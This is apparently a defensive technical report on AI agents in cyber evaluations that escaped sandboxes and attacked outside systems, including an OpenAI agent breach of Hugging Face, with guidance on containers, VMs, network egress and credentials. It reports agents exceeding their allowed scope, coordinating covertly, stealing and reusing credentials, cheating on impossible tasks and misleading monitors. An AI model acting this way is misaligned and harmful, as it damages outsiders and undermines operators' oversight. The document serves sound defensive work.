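Mythos 5 has the worst result in both columns, but the results for the newer Claude models differ widely between the tests, partly because Anthropic defines harm more broadly. Anthropic's scenarios also had no solution within the stated scope, and the program that ran them tried to provoke bad behaviour, so Anthropic's percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

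UK AISI's low figures may understate the risk. The newer Claude models often suspected that the exercise was an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement this explains. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 held back, but they mostly cited practical obstacles rather than the harm to outsiders, so they might do worse in an exercise where the attack was easier.

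A decision during training may have contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour. Anthropic had prepared exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but left them out of the final version, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers this a mistake.

The alignment failures look real, at least in Mythos 5, but they do not replace the operational explanation. Anthropic still believes that the Irregular incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The models' behaviour matters to an operator mainly because it means that the easier fix, correcting the prompt and leaving the network open, would not be enough.

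Nearly all of this evidence comes from organisations that built the models or ran the tests. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. UK AISI is also giving METR transcripts for a separate review. Neither review appears to have been published by early November 2026. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but that report covers the company's use of AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

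### Detecting an attack during an attack exercise

The attacks on outsiders were hard to spot among thousands of legitimate attacks on simulated targets. Irregular says existing monitoring tools flag most of what a model is supposed to do in these exercises. Its customers typically want results within 48–72 hours. The incidents usually began hundreds of turns into a run, so a short trial run could have looked normal. A direct test of whether the machines could reach the internet would have exposed the fault before the first run.

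Neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had noticed the intrusion. The January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. UK AISI discovered the activity in its own runs sooner, on the fourth day, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. This was fortunate, because the team was using general monitoring and nobody was watching the evaluation itself. UK AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

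Anthropic later checked which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Claude Code's auto mode, the automatic permission check, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests the research model's run looked too much like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode has instructions to allow.

Another monitor, which reviews transcripts after a run, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning had convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages, tool calls and results, it flagged about 50%. But with the research model, the monitor caught the incident only through what the model wrote about the harm it had done. An operator who uses a model as a monitor may therefore want to run it both with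 and without the agent's reasoning. Anthropic reports that its newer monitors, designed to block sandbox escapes as they happen, reliably catch all of these behaviours.

### How often runs reach outsiders

At Anthropic, six runs out of 141,006 is about 0.004%, or one in 23,500. This is consistent with Irregular's estimate of fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. At UK AISI, ten runs out of 122 is about 8%. If runs are independent and each has probability *p* of an incident, the chance of at least one incident in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance is about 4% over 1,000 runs at Anthropic's rate and about 99% over 50 runs at UK AISI's.

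UK AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's, but the two organisations counted different things, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more dangerous UK AISI's evaluation was. Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real system. UK AISI also counted failed attempts and actions such as registering an outside account, so even its most serious case might not have met Anthropic's definition.

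The two totals also count different kinds of runs. Anthropic's 141,006 runs come from its cybersecurity evaluations generally, and many may have given the model no reason to look beyond the intended target. UK AISI's 122 come from one difficult exercise with recent models and open internet access. The most useful figure for an operator would be the share of runs that reach outsiders once the network is open and the task has gone wrong. Calculating that share for Irregular's scenarios would require the number of runs of each affected scenario, which could be a tiny part of the 141,006.

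Anthropic's rate is also an undercount, since its first search missed the January case. Adding that run to the other six would not correct the rate, because the run came from transcripts that were not included in the original total.

Even within UK AISI's evaluation, the overall rate of 8% is a poor guide to any particular model. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined. At Mythos 5's rate, ten runs would give a 90% chance of at least one incident.

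A more basic problem with the formula is that the runs were not independent. At UK AISI, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. The first incident therefore made later ones more likely, and a new evaluation without such leftovers might start with a lower rate of incidents. Opus 4.7's runs may not have been independent either. During one of them, the agent found accounts on the real company's system with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created.

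Runs can also be linked because they share a fault. Suppose that one task pack in 1,000 has an open network and a misleading target, and that 4.25% of the runs on such a pack reach outsiders. The average across all packs is about the same as Anthropic's rate. An operator who runs 1,000 different packs once each has about a 4% chance of at least one incident, compared with about 0.1% for an operator who runs one pack 1,000 times, because that one pack is probably sound. If the pack is faulty, the second operator would expect about 42 incidents, and could prevent most of them by stopping at the first.

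## What containers and virtual machines isolate

The attacks on outsiders travelled through open networks, so a stronger barrier around the agent's machine would not have stopped them. Containers and VMs protect the operator's own machine and the other runs on it. How well they do so depends largely on the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory, devices and network connections. To use any of these, a program has to make a *system call*, a request to the kernel to do something such as open a file or start another program. If the agent's programs make their system calls to the host's kernel, a flaw in that kernel can give them control of the whole machine.

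The table lists six arrangements, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Boundary | What the agent's programs share with the host | What has to fail before they get out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | The kernel, files, network and operator's permissions | Nothing |
| Container | The kernel | A setting, the container software or the host's kernel |
| Container with a user-space kernel | The kernel, through a much smaller set of system calls | A setting or the user-space kernel, and usually the host's kernel too |
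| MicroVM | The hardware, through a hypervisor and a few virtual devices | The hypervisor or one of those devices |
| Full VM | The hardware, through a hypervisor and many virtual devices | The hypervisor or one of those devices |
| Separate physical machine | Only the network and anything plugged into both machines | The network's rules or another machine's defences |

### Processes and containers

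An ordinary process has the permissions of the user who started it. Inspect's `local` option works this way, so the agent can read and delete whatever the operator can. It adds no barrier, so it doesn't reduce speed or compatibility or use extra memory.

Operating systems can also confine a single process. On Linux, Landlock restricts the files that a process can open, and seccomp filters its system calls. *Sandlock* (2026) describes a tool that confines agents' code using features that don't require administrator rights, and that is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds. The paper argues that setting up a container or microVM is excessive for a Python program that runs for 50 milliseconds. That is a good argument for short snippets, but an agent task lasts much longer, and the confined process still uses the host's kernel.

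A container combines several kernel features. Namespaces give its programs their own view of the files, network and running processes, and control groups limit how much memory and processor time they can use. Linux also divides the powers of root, the administrator account, into capabilities, so a container can have some of those powers without the rest. A seccomp filter blocks system calls that most programs don't need. *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* (2024) describes the result as the illusion of running on a dedicated system.

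A container only appears to be a separate system. Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, explain that containers began with namespaces alone and gained the other layers of isolation over time. The kernel enforces every layer, so an attacker who controls the kernel can bypass them all. They find that container escapes usually include a kernel exploit. Moore and Zenla work for Edera, whose product replaces ordinary containers with VMs, but their description of this weakness is uncontroversial.

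Flaws in the container software can also expose the host. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a 2024 flaw in runc, the program that starts Docker's containers, that could let a crafted container reach the host's files. The developers have fixed it, but the fix protects only operators who install it. UK AISI warns that Inspect's start-up checks confirm that Docker has the features Inspect needs, but not that it has the latest security updates. The operator has to keep Docker, runc and the host's operating system up to date, including when Docker runs on a remote machine.

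Containers have less overhead than VMs. In Moore and Zenla's tests, Docker started a container in 381 milliseconds. A container needs no memory for a second operating system, and most Linux software runs in it unchanged.

On Macs and Windows PCs, Docker Desktop runs Linux containers inside its own VM. An agent that exploited the kernel to escape its container would first reach that VM, not the host. It could still change any folder the operator had shared with the container.

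### Containers with their own kernel program

gVisor, which OpenAI used to run HumanEval's programs, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program without special privileges, which is why engineers call it a *user-space* kernel. When software in the container makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and passes it to a component named Sentry, which handles the call itself where possible. Sentry has to send file operations to another component, Gofer, according to *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021). The agent therefore can't easily send an unusual system call straight to the host's kernel, where it might trigger a flaw.

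*Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation as weaker than full virtualisation because gVisor's Sentry and Gofer still depend on the host's kernel. It adds that some programs that work in Docker don't work in gVisor, which doesn't implement every system call. *Are Unikernels Ready for Serverless on the Edge?* reports high system call overheads and slower reads and writes for gVisor.

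These drawbacks affect coding benchmarks more than most software. Building a program can involve opening thousands of small files, and *Sandlock* identifies build tools as a source of compatibility problems with gVisor. A task might time out or fail because of the sandbox, and the harness would count it as the model's failure. The operator can check for this before an evaluation by running the pack's reference solutions under gVisor. If a solution that passes in Docker fails there, the sandbox is the likely cause.

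### MicroVMs, full VMs and separate machines

Each VM runs its own kernel, called the *guest kernel*. The *hypervisor* divides the real hardware between VMs, and other software on the host emulates devices such as disks and network cards. An agent can become root in its VM and take over the guest kernel without reaching the host. To escape the VM, it must also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or in one of the virtual devices.

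A *microVM* is a VM with most of the virtual devices removed. Amazon's Firecracker creates microVMs for short cloud jobs, and Kata Containers puts each container in a lightweight VM. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, chose Firecracker because it has few devices to attack and starts quickly enough to give each job its own VM. With Firecracker, the host also controls which communication channels the VM gets.

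*Tracekit Box* puts Firecracker's start-up time in the low hundreds of milliseconds, and *The Serverless Computing Survey* (2021) gives 50–500 milliseconds for both Firecracker and Kata. Edera's VMs took about 1.1 seconds to start, 740 milliseconds longer than Docker. These start-up times come from different machines and don't all cover the same steps, so they can't show which system is fastest. Once running, Edera's VMs were 2.14% slower than Docker on processor-heavy work. Moore and Zenla say earlier studies had reported virtualisation overheads of at least 5%.

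Memory can be a bigger constraint. *TideSand* (2026) tracked two agent tasks and found that processor use came in bursts while memory stayed occupied between them. An agent's sandbox therefore holds its memory even while the model generates its next step. Containers do this too, but each VM also needs memory for its own kernel and file cache, so an operator may run out of memory with fewer VMs than containers, even if the processors are mostly idle.

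Compatibility depends on the product. *SideKernel* (2026) compares five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on Macs, using 23 tests of what a developer could do in each. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each passed 19 tests, while SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru each passed 12. SideKernel's developers ran the comparison, and they caution that it covers only the barriers they chose to test. The products also have different purposes, and an unattended benchmark may not need some of the conveniences that a developer would want.

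Many cloud servers can't run microVMs. Firecracker needs the processor's virtualisation features, but an ordinary cloud server is already a VM and often has no access to them. The operator then has to find a provider that allows VMs inside VMs or rent a whole physical machine. Moore and Zenla put the price of a physical machine at Amazon at more than $4 an hour, compared with less than one cent for the smallest ordinary server. The difference in cost per run is smaller, since one large machine can host many microVMs, but small teams might still avoid them because of the hourly price.

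A full VM imitates a complete computer, so it can run Windows or an unusual Linux kernel, which some tasks require. Its additional devices also give an agent more code to attack, so a microVM may be harder to escape, even though it appears lower in the table. Inspect can use full VMs through its Proxmox and Vagrant plugins, but UK AISI's documentation lists both as incompatible with Dockerfiles, the format most third-party packs use to describe their environments. The operator would have to rebuild each environment as a VM or install Docker inside one.

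A separate physical machine removes the shared hypervisor. An agent that breaks out of its container or VM reaches a computer with nothing else of value on it, provided the operator hasn't stored keys or other projects there. The machine takes longer to reset after a suspected escape, because the operator has to reinstall the system instead of deleting a VM. It still needs network rules, since an agent with full control of the machine can attack anything the machine can reach.

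### Settings that remove the protection

A container provides its nominal isolation only if the operator hasn't given the agent another way out. The permission checklist in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* advises benchmark designers to grant only the capabilities a task needs, keep control sockets and privileged devices out of the sandbox, limit internet access, mount host folders read-only where possible and review permissions for each task. The table applies this advice, along with UK AISI's warnings, to the settings that matter most.

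| Setting | What it gives the agent | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Writable folder from the host | The operator's real files, and possibly the settings for later runs | Copy the files in, or use storage that Docker manages |
| Access to the Docker socket | Control of the host's container manager | Leave it out, or give the task its own Docker inside a VM |
| Privileged mode | Nearly all of root's powers and the host's devices | Add only the capability that the task needs |
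| Host devices | Direct use of disks or other hardware | Leave out any device that the task doesn't use |
| Root user in the container | Control of everything in the container and more ways to attack the kernel | Run as an ordinary user |

Programs send commands to Docker through the Docker socket. Docker normally runs as root on the host and can start new containers with any access it likes, so an agent that can use the socket effectively has root access to the host. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* found that AgentBench, a collection of agent tests, ran the container for its database tasks as root with the host's Docker socket mounted inside. The tasks needed neither root nor the socket, because their grader only compared answers with the expected ones. A separate flaw let an agent's answer run as code in that container, and the socket would have let that code damage the whole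 host as well as falsify the score.

Mounting even a single folder can be risky. UK AISI explains that an agent with write access to the folder could change a compose file stored there to give later runs more privileges. The agent could also replace something in the folder with a link that points a later run's mount to other files on the host. The first run might look normal, and the damage would appear in another task.

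Inspect blocks writable host mounts and also rejects read-only ones if the container's other privileges could make them writable. But these checks cover only mounts, so a configuration can pass them and still be unsafe, for example if an operator gives the container privileged mode, a host device or the Docker socket.

Running the agent as an ordinary user is the least dependable of the precautions. It limits accidents and removes some routes to the kernel, but a capable model may become root anyway. This restriction can also break tasks that have to install system software. If a task needs root, putting the container in a VM makes more sense than assuming the agent will stay within an ordinary account.

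Operators can easily overlook the checklist's advice to review permissions task by task. If one task out of a hundred needs an extra capability, an operator may enable it for all of them because the harness has a single default. The other ninety-nine tasks then run with a permission they don't need and that an agent could use to escape the sandbox.

### Hostile packs, hostile agents and the shared kernel

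The shared kernel adds little risk if the task pack isn't malicious and the agent is merely careless. A mistake such as deleting the wrong folder doesn't compromise the kernel. Escaping a container usually takes a precise series of unusual operations, which a confused agent is very unlikely to perform by chance.

A hostile author can prepare those operations in advance and put them in a set-up or test script, where they run regardless of what the model does. But operators use different kernels with different updates, so a prepared attack may not work on every machine. A hostile or overreaching agent can examine the machine it is on and try something else when an attempt fails. A hostile author and such an agent together are a greater risk, because a security pack can legitimately contain attack tools and the agent can adapt them to the operator's machine.

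*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) introduces SandboxEscapeBench and shows that frontier models could escape containers with known weaknesses. According to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, the team ran every container inside a hardened VM.

An agent that takes over the host's kernel can also reach other runs. By default, Inspect's Docker provider runs up to two sandboxes per processor at a time, or 32 on a 16-processor machine. On such a machine, the agent could reach the files, results and any keys in up to 31 other containers. If the operator is comparing several models, one model's escape could corrupt the other models' scores. Running each sandbox in a separate VM would confine a kernel compromise to the run that caused it.

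Security benchmarks have a further problem. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that the evaluation environment must be more secure than the target. They give the example of a thoroughly checked cryptographic library on an average Linux system. An agent that has to find a flaw in the library may find it easier to get past the container and read the answer on the host. In terms of effort, every task has to satisfy

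*E* > *T*,

where *E* is the cost of breaking the environment and *T* is the cost of solving the task. As benchmark designers add harder targets, *T* rises, and a sandbox that was adequate for the old tasks may no longer be adequate for the new ones.

Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest estimating *E* by giving an agent a budget, such as $10,000, and telling it to break the environment. If the agent fails, the evaluator treats the environment as secure for tasks that cost less than this to solve. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee security. The evaluator would also have to repeat the test for new models, because a better model may find a way out for much less.

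The comparison with *T* is more useful for protecting the scores than for protecting the machine. A faulty task may have no solution, as happened in some of Irregular's runs. *T* is then infinite, and no sandbox can satisfy the inequality. To keep the machine safe, the sandbox therefore has to withstand everything the agent can attempt within the run's time and spending limits, however easy the task was meant to be.

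### What a VM leaves open

A VM can fail in the same way as a container if the agent finds a flaw in the layer beneath it. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which a researcher asked GPT 5.6-Cyber to escape from the kind of VM the researcher would normally use as a sandbox. The VM ran on a Linux desktop using QEMU and KVM, which are both widely used. The model escaped three times. It first used recently disclosed flaws in the host's kernel. After the researcher installed every available update, the model used disclosed flaws that the updates didn't yet cover. When the researcher rebuilt QEMU from the latest source code, the model found several previously unknown flaws.

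The security writer Bruce Schneier says of using a VM to contain an agent, "It won't work". *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that an off-the-shelf VM exposes too much code to attack, and that giving it a display exposes more. The test supports this for a model with strong hacking skills, explicit instructions to escape and hours to work. It is weaker evidence about an agent fixing a bug, which would first have to decide to attack the VM. The test also covered only one desktop configuration, and a microVM with no display and few devices would have exposed less to attack.

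MicroVMs have had flaws too. Moore and Zenla cite attacks on Kata and Firecracker that exploit how KVM, which is part of the Linux kernel, passes operations to the host. They add that a hypervisor built on KVM still depends on the whole kernel. An agent can reach less of the kernel from a VM than from a container, but the operator still has to install updates.

An agent in a virtual machine can affect the host through shared folders without exploiting a flaw in the hypervisor. According to the University of Cambridge's guidance on Docker Sandboxes, each agent works in a microVM with its own Docker, so it can build and run containers without touching the host's. It can't see host processes or files outside the project, but it can access the project folder and anything else the user shares with it. The agent could delete the original files or leave a script there that the user later runs on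 the host.

Convenience features tend to increase this kind of exposure. SideKernel is designed to make working in a microVM as much like working on the host as possible. Developers may want that, but an evaluation operator usually needs only to put a task in and take results out, and has to check every additional shared folder or automatic connection.

Open networks are the remaining gap, as UK AISI's July incident showed.

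### Airlock: a second VM for the guard

Even a sound VM can be a weak defence if the agent's supervisor, the software that decides which files and websites the agent can use and keeps the log, runs beside it. If the agent takes over the VM or host where the supervisor runs, it can change the rules and erase the log. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) propose running the agent and its supervisor in separate VMs. They cite an OpenAI report on agents that escaped from several sandboxes during training.

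Both are *confidential VMs*, whose memory the processor's hardware and firmware protect from the host and from other VMs. The agent's VM has no network card or disk of its own. The other VM, called the Airlock VM, provides its only working connections, which are a socket for network traffic and a file system. When the agent tries to open a website, the request goes to the Airlock VM, which checks it against the operator's rules, opens the connection itself and passes the data back. File requests follow a similar path. The real keys also stay in the Airlock VM, and the agent gets fake ones.

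The design assumes that the agent will take over its own VM, including the kernel, and that the host may help it. The agent still can't change the rules, because they are in a different VM. The Airlock VM also copies its log to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but no changes. An attacker who later takes over the Airlock VM too can't rewrite entries already in the ledger, but might remove the last few seconds of file activity.

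Abdollahi and colleagues measured the cost on 12 tasks, running each six times with Airlock and six times without.

| Measure | One confidential VM | Airlock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 85.7 s | 91.4 s | +7% |
| Local work, all tasks | 15.5 s | 20.7 s | +33% |
| Local work, disk-heavy tasks | 15.3 s | 16.5 s | +8% |
| Local work, memory-heavy tasks | 14.7 s | 19.6 s | +33% |
| Local work, network-heavy tasks | 16.5 s | 25.9 s | +57% |
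| One local tool call | 1.04 s | 1.28 s | +23% |

The whole task slowed by only 7% because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. The outside ledger adds about another 4%, mainly because each new secure web connection waits about a quarter of a second for its log entry. The disk-heavy tasks finished slightly faster overall with Airlock because the number of steps varied between runs, although local work took 28% longer per step.

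Some operations slowed much more. The socket moved 51–70% less data per second than a connection within one VM. Throughput fell by no more than 14% for most file operations, but by 35% when a program waited for every small write to reach the disk. This would slow database tasks more than ordinary coding tasks. The Airlock VM also used 1 GB of the 3 GB of available memory.

These figures compare two confidential VMs with one, so they don't show how much moving from an ordinary Docker container to Airlock would slow a task down. No commercial processor supported the required Arm technology when the team built the prototype, so they measured speed on a small development board that imitates the missing features in software. They expect hardware with those features to be faster.

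The security claims are based on analysis of the design, since the experiments measure performance and don't test the Airlock VM against a capable agent. That VM still contains a Linux kernel, and by the team's count, Airlock adds about 9,500 lines of code to the parts that must resist attack. The design also deliberately leaves some risks unaddressed, including an agent's misuse of websites that the rules allow and some hidden channels between the agent and a malicious host.

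### Is a container enough?

A well-configured container is a reasonable choice for most benchmarks. The typical task is a programming exercise, and the most likely harm is an accidental deletion, which a container with no mounted host directories or keys contains well. Packs and harnesses already use Docker, so the operator can run the environment as its author tested it. Each extra layer adds settings that can be misconfigured, and an operator who understands Docker may configure it more safely than an unfamiliar hypervisor.

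Startup time is a poor reason to prefer containers. Edera's VM took 740 milliseconds longer to start, which is less than 1% of an 86-second task like those in Airlock's tests. The memory and hardware that VMs need, and the work of rebuilding environments for them, are more serious drawbacks.

Rashidi's survey found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against each other on a shared benchmark, so there is little direct evidence of how much safer a VM is. The ranking therefore depends on what each design exposes to the agent and on the flaws people have found so far. Both favour VMs over containers, but they don't give an operator a probability of escape for either.

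The strongest argument for VMs is that they limit the damage from ordinary mistakes, which matters more here than their resistance to sophisticated exploits. An operator who overlooks a Docker socket in a third-party compose file gives the agent control of the machine running Docker. If that machine is a disposable VM with no shared folders or valuable keys, the agent controls only a VM that the operator already planned to delete. Such a VM also limits the damage from privileged mode and most missed updates. Since a third-party pack can contain hundreds of configuration files, it is safer to assume that a reviewer will miss something.

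An operator can combine containers with a VM by renting an ordinary cloud server, which is itself a VM, installing Docker there and running the pack's containers unchanged. This puts a hypervisor between the pack and the operator's own computer without requiring VMs inside VMs or a rented physical machine. The server must not have a role or stored key that gives access to the operator's other cloud systems, because an agent could use that access without breaking the hypervisor.

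One VM around the whole evaluation doesn't protect the runs from each other. That is acceptable for bug-fixing tasks, where an escape is unlikely and the operator can repeat the evaluation if one happens. When the tasks include working attacks or the model has strong hacking skills, a VM for each run is worth the extra memory. UK AISI similarly recommends its Proxmox plugin for high-risk evaluations and offers Docker as the easy way to start. Given the Trail of Bits test, an operator who asks a frontier model to break out of a sandbox should also keep anything they can't risk losing off the VM's host.

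## Control of the network and of credentials

Even a perfect VM doesn't restrict what an agent does through connections the operator allows, as UK AISI's July incident showed. It also doesn't limit what a secret inside the VM can unlock elsewhere, because a cloud provider accepts a working key from any machine.

The operator therefore has to control *egress*, the network traffic that leaves the sandbox, and decide which credentials the agent can reach. Each control limits the damage if the other fails. A credential is much harder to steal from a sandbox with no egress, although it could still leave in the logs and files that the harness collects. An agent that escapes without credentials has to find some, which may not take long. In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, one agent found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset.

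### Five levels of network access

| Control | What it permits | How it fails | Tasks that stop working |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Commands and files that the harness passes in and out | A setting in the pack reopens the network, or a tool runs outside the sandbox | Those that install packages, read current web pages or call live services |
| Simulated services | Requests to local copies of websites and other services | A missing function makes the task impossible, or a forgotten route leads outside | Those that need anything the author didn't copy |
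| Allowlist | Connections to named destinations | A permitted service accepts uploads or passes requests on | Open-ended research and anything that needs an unlisted site |
| Filtering proxy | Requests that satisfy rules on destination and type | The rules miss a way of sending data, or the agent takes over the proxy | Those with software that rejects the proxy or doesn't use web protocols |
| Open internet | Everything | No technical barrier protects outsiders | None, but changing websites make results hard to repeat |

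An agent without network access can still run commands, because the harness passes them in through Docker. The main drawback is that the agent can't download software to install, as the *HarnessSecurity-Bench* results showed. If installing every package in advance is impractical, the operator can copy the packages to a local server with no outside connection. Running the reference solutions first will show which packages are missing from the server.

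An *allowlist* is a list of the only destinations that the sandbox may contact. Many tasks need only a package registry and a code-hosting site, but even a list that short can be unsafe. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) points out that people usually judge each entry by what data could leave through it and overlook what the destination itself can reach. If the only entry is a package proxy that can contact the whole internet, an agent that takes over the proxy can too. Code-hosting sites are built for publishing, so an agent with an account can reach strangers there without exploiting any flaw.

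The list of approved destinations also has to apply to where a connection ends up. Straiker, an AI security company, says an approved destination must remain the same after name lookup, redirection or delegation. Otherwise, a permitted site could send the agent on to a forbidden one after the check. Name lookups need restricting as well, because an agent can send data out in the names it looks up.

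A filtering proxy inspects each request, so it can allow downloads and refuse uploads. The proxy has to decrypt encrypted traffic to inspect it, and some software then rejects the connection. Read-only access is also hard to enforce. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents posted on a public wiki from an environment that was supposed to allow only reading, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). Even a request that changes nothing on a website can carry data out in its URL.

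### The Hugging Face breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each run had its own container. Many tasks required software, so the containers could contact Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally to keep them away from public registries. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to reach the internet, then used exposed credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems.

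Most of the agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had turned off its usual cyber filters for the test. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through Artifactory. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

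ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the vulnerability the task specifies. METR found that agents given these impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, which helped lead them to Artifactory and then to the other agents' messages.

A service that every run can contact greatly increases the effect of a single discovery. If each of 10,000 isolated agents has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out, one agent escapes on average. If the agents can exchange messages through the service, the chance that at least one finds a way out is the same, about 63%, but all 10,000 can then use it, so the expected number of escapes rises to as many as 6,300.

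OpenAI's timeline shows several points at which staff could have stopped the activity.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other notes in Artifactory and, by 26 May, reached the internet through it | An internal team noticed messages between agents and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator control of Artifactory | A monitoring tool flagged network scanning. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, and the on-call team advised that the run need not stop |
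| 4–7 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Staff found the takeover, rebuilt the service, removed its shared credential from new jobs and resumed cyber evaluations |
| 8–13 July | Reached the internet again, and broke into Hugging Face from 11 July | OpenAI did not detect the break-in |
| 16–17 July | Not specified | After Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
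| 19–20 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research systems | An alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37. They made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

Unknown flaws made the escape possible, but they don't explain why it lasted so long. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, and that its incident response leaders didn't recognize the significance of the messages between agents. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in. The monitoring tool had worked and staff had identified the right evaluation, but nobody stopped that evaluation.

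OpenAI's repair in early July also dealt with the wrong problem. It blocked the route agents had used to gain administrator control, but Artifactory could still contact the internet. Agents got out again on 8 July, the day after cyber evaluations resumed.

GitLab recommends four precautions for a package proxy: block functions that an ordinary download never uses, restrict the proxy's outbound connections to the registries it serves, watch for unusual traffic, and secure any service that untrusted code can reach as thoroughly as one on the public internet. Restricting outbound connections is probably the most valuable, because it can work even against an unknown flaw. A separate firewall has to enforce the restriction, or an agent that takes over the proxy might remove it. GitLab's advice, published before OpenAI's technical report, describes the escape as taking an hour. OpenAI's timeline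 puts the first internet access through Artifactory about six weeks earlier, so there was much more time to intervene than GitLab's account suggests.

METR's investigation supports the figures for messages and agents, but OpenAI's account of its own response was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could examine. The investigators spent six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They warn that the model made errors and may have described the agents too charitably.

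### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

Almost every evaluation needs a key for the model provider's API. Inspect's built-in agents and Harbor's Terminus-2 call the model from outside the container, so the key never has to enter it. Coding agents such as Claude Code often run inside the container and need a *broker*, a small program outside the container that holds the real key. The agent's software sends each model request to the broker with a temporary token that works nowhere else. The broker checks which run the token belongs to and whether that run has budget left, then adds the real key and forwards the request. An agent that steals the token can use it only to make model calls through the same broker.

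The broker is a permitted service, so it carries the same risk as Artifactory. It should forward only requests to the model's API. Some providers' APIs offer web search or code execution on the provider's servers. The broker has to block those features too, or the agent will have internet access through the API.

Some tasks need a real key in the sandbox, such as a test of how an agent manages a cloud service. The operator can restrict the key to that service, make it expire soon and set a spending limit. The most the operator can then lose in charges is either the spending limit or the most a thief could spend before the key expires, whichever is smaller. This assumes that the provider enforces the limit immediately, which the operator should check. Expiry alone is a weaker protection. In the Hugging Face breach, stolen production credentials appeared on the agents' message board 26 minutes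 after the first confirmed leak, so a key that expired after an hour would still have been useful to them.

Each run should also have its own credential. OpenAI had given many jobs the same Artifactory credential, and agents used it to set up their first message board without exploiting any flaw. Separate credentials let staff see which run did what and cut off one run without stopping the others.

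A new account with no access to other projects is better for the agent than the operator's personal account. A developer's own code-hosting token often covers every project they can edit, and anything the agent posts with it appears under their name. The operator also has to revoke the new account's tokens after the run. Otherwise another agent may reuse one, as OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did in UK AISI's tests.

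Keys can also enter a sandbox by accident. A program normally inherits the environment variables of the program that started it, so if an operator launches a harness from a terminal that holds cloud keys, every tool the harness starts on the host may receive them. Docker doesn't copy the host's variables into containers by default, but a compose file or harness setting can. The safest approach is to start with an empty environment and add each variable by name. Many cloud servers also supply temporary credentials to any program that requests them from a fixed internal address, so the operator should block that address or give the server no permissions.

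Removing keys from the sandbox doesn't help much if an agent can take over a neighbouring machine that holds them. On 19 July, agents used credentials from OpenAI's compromised systems to read 956 secrets in the company's cloud storage for keys and passwords, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Straiker advises operators to keep the credential broker, the monitoring and the shutdown controls on separate hardware or in an independently managed service. Straiker has a commercial interest in this advice, but OpenAI's experience supports it.

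### Testing the network before a run

Writing "you have no internet access" in a prompt does not change any Docker or firewall settings. This statement was false in Irregular's environments, and Anthropic thinks the models there might have behaved differently if they had been told they had access.

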